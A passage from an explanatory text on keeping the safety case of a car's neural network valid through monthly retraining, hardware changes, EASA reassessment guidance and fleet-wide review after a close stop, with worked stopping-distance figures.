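The National Academies expect any system in an open world to keep encountering new things. They therefore want developers to keep detecting novelties, collecting data about them and retraining the network for as long as the system is in use. But the claims about the network's hazards and about false alarms have to be checked again after every retraining, so a developer who updates the network each month has to measure coverage just as often.

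The developers can reduce this work by making the case depend on the network as little as possible. They do not have to retest a hazard after an update if they have moved it from the measured part of the case to the proved part. The 30 km/h limit beside parked vehicles moves the hazard of a lorry 8 m away into the proved part.

Changes elsewhere also need checking, even if they look minor. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA's guidance requires an analysis of which assurance objectives to reassess when the hardware or software that runs a network changes. In the car, a larger network on the same chip could delay the monitor even if the monitor's code is unchanged, unless the developers have shown that the two are isolated.

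Some triggers come from events on the road rather than from the developers. A single stop that leaves only 4 m is enough reason to reopen the claims about the laser, the monitor and the brakes for the whole fleet, since all the cars share one design. The fleet may be able to keep running at a lower speed while engineers look for the cause. At 30 km/h, a car needs only 10.2 m to stop even if its brakes deliver half the assumed deceleration, so a temporary limit at that speed would leave almost 10 m to spare under the 20 m rule.
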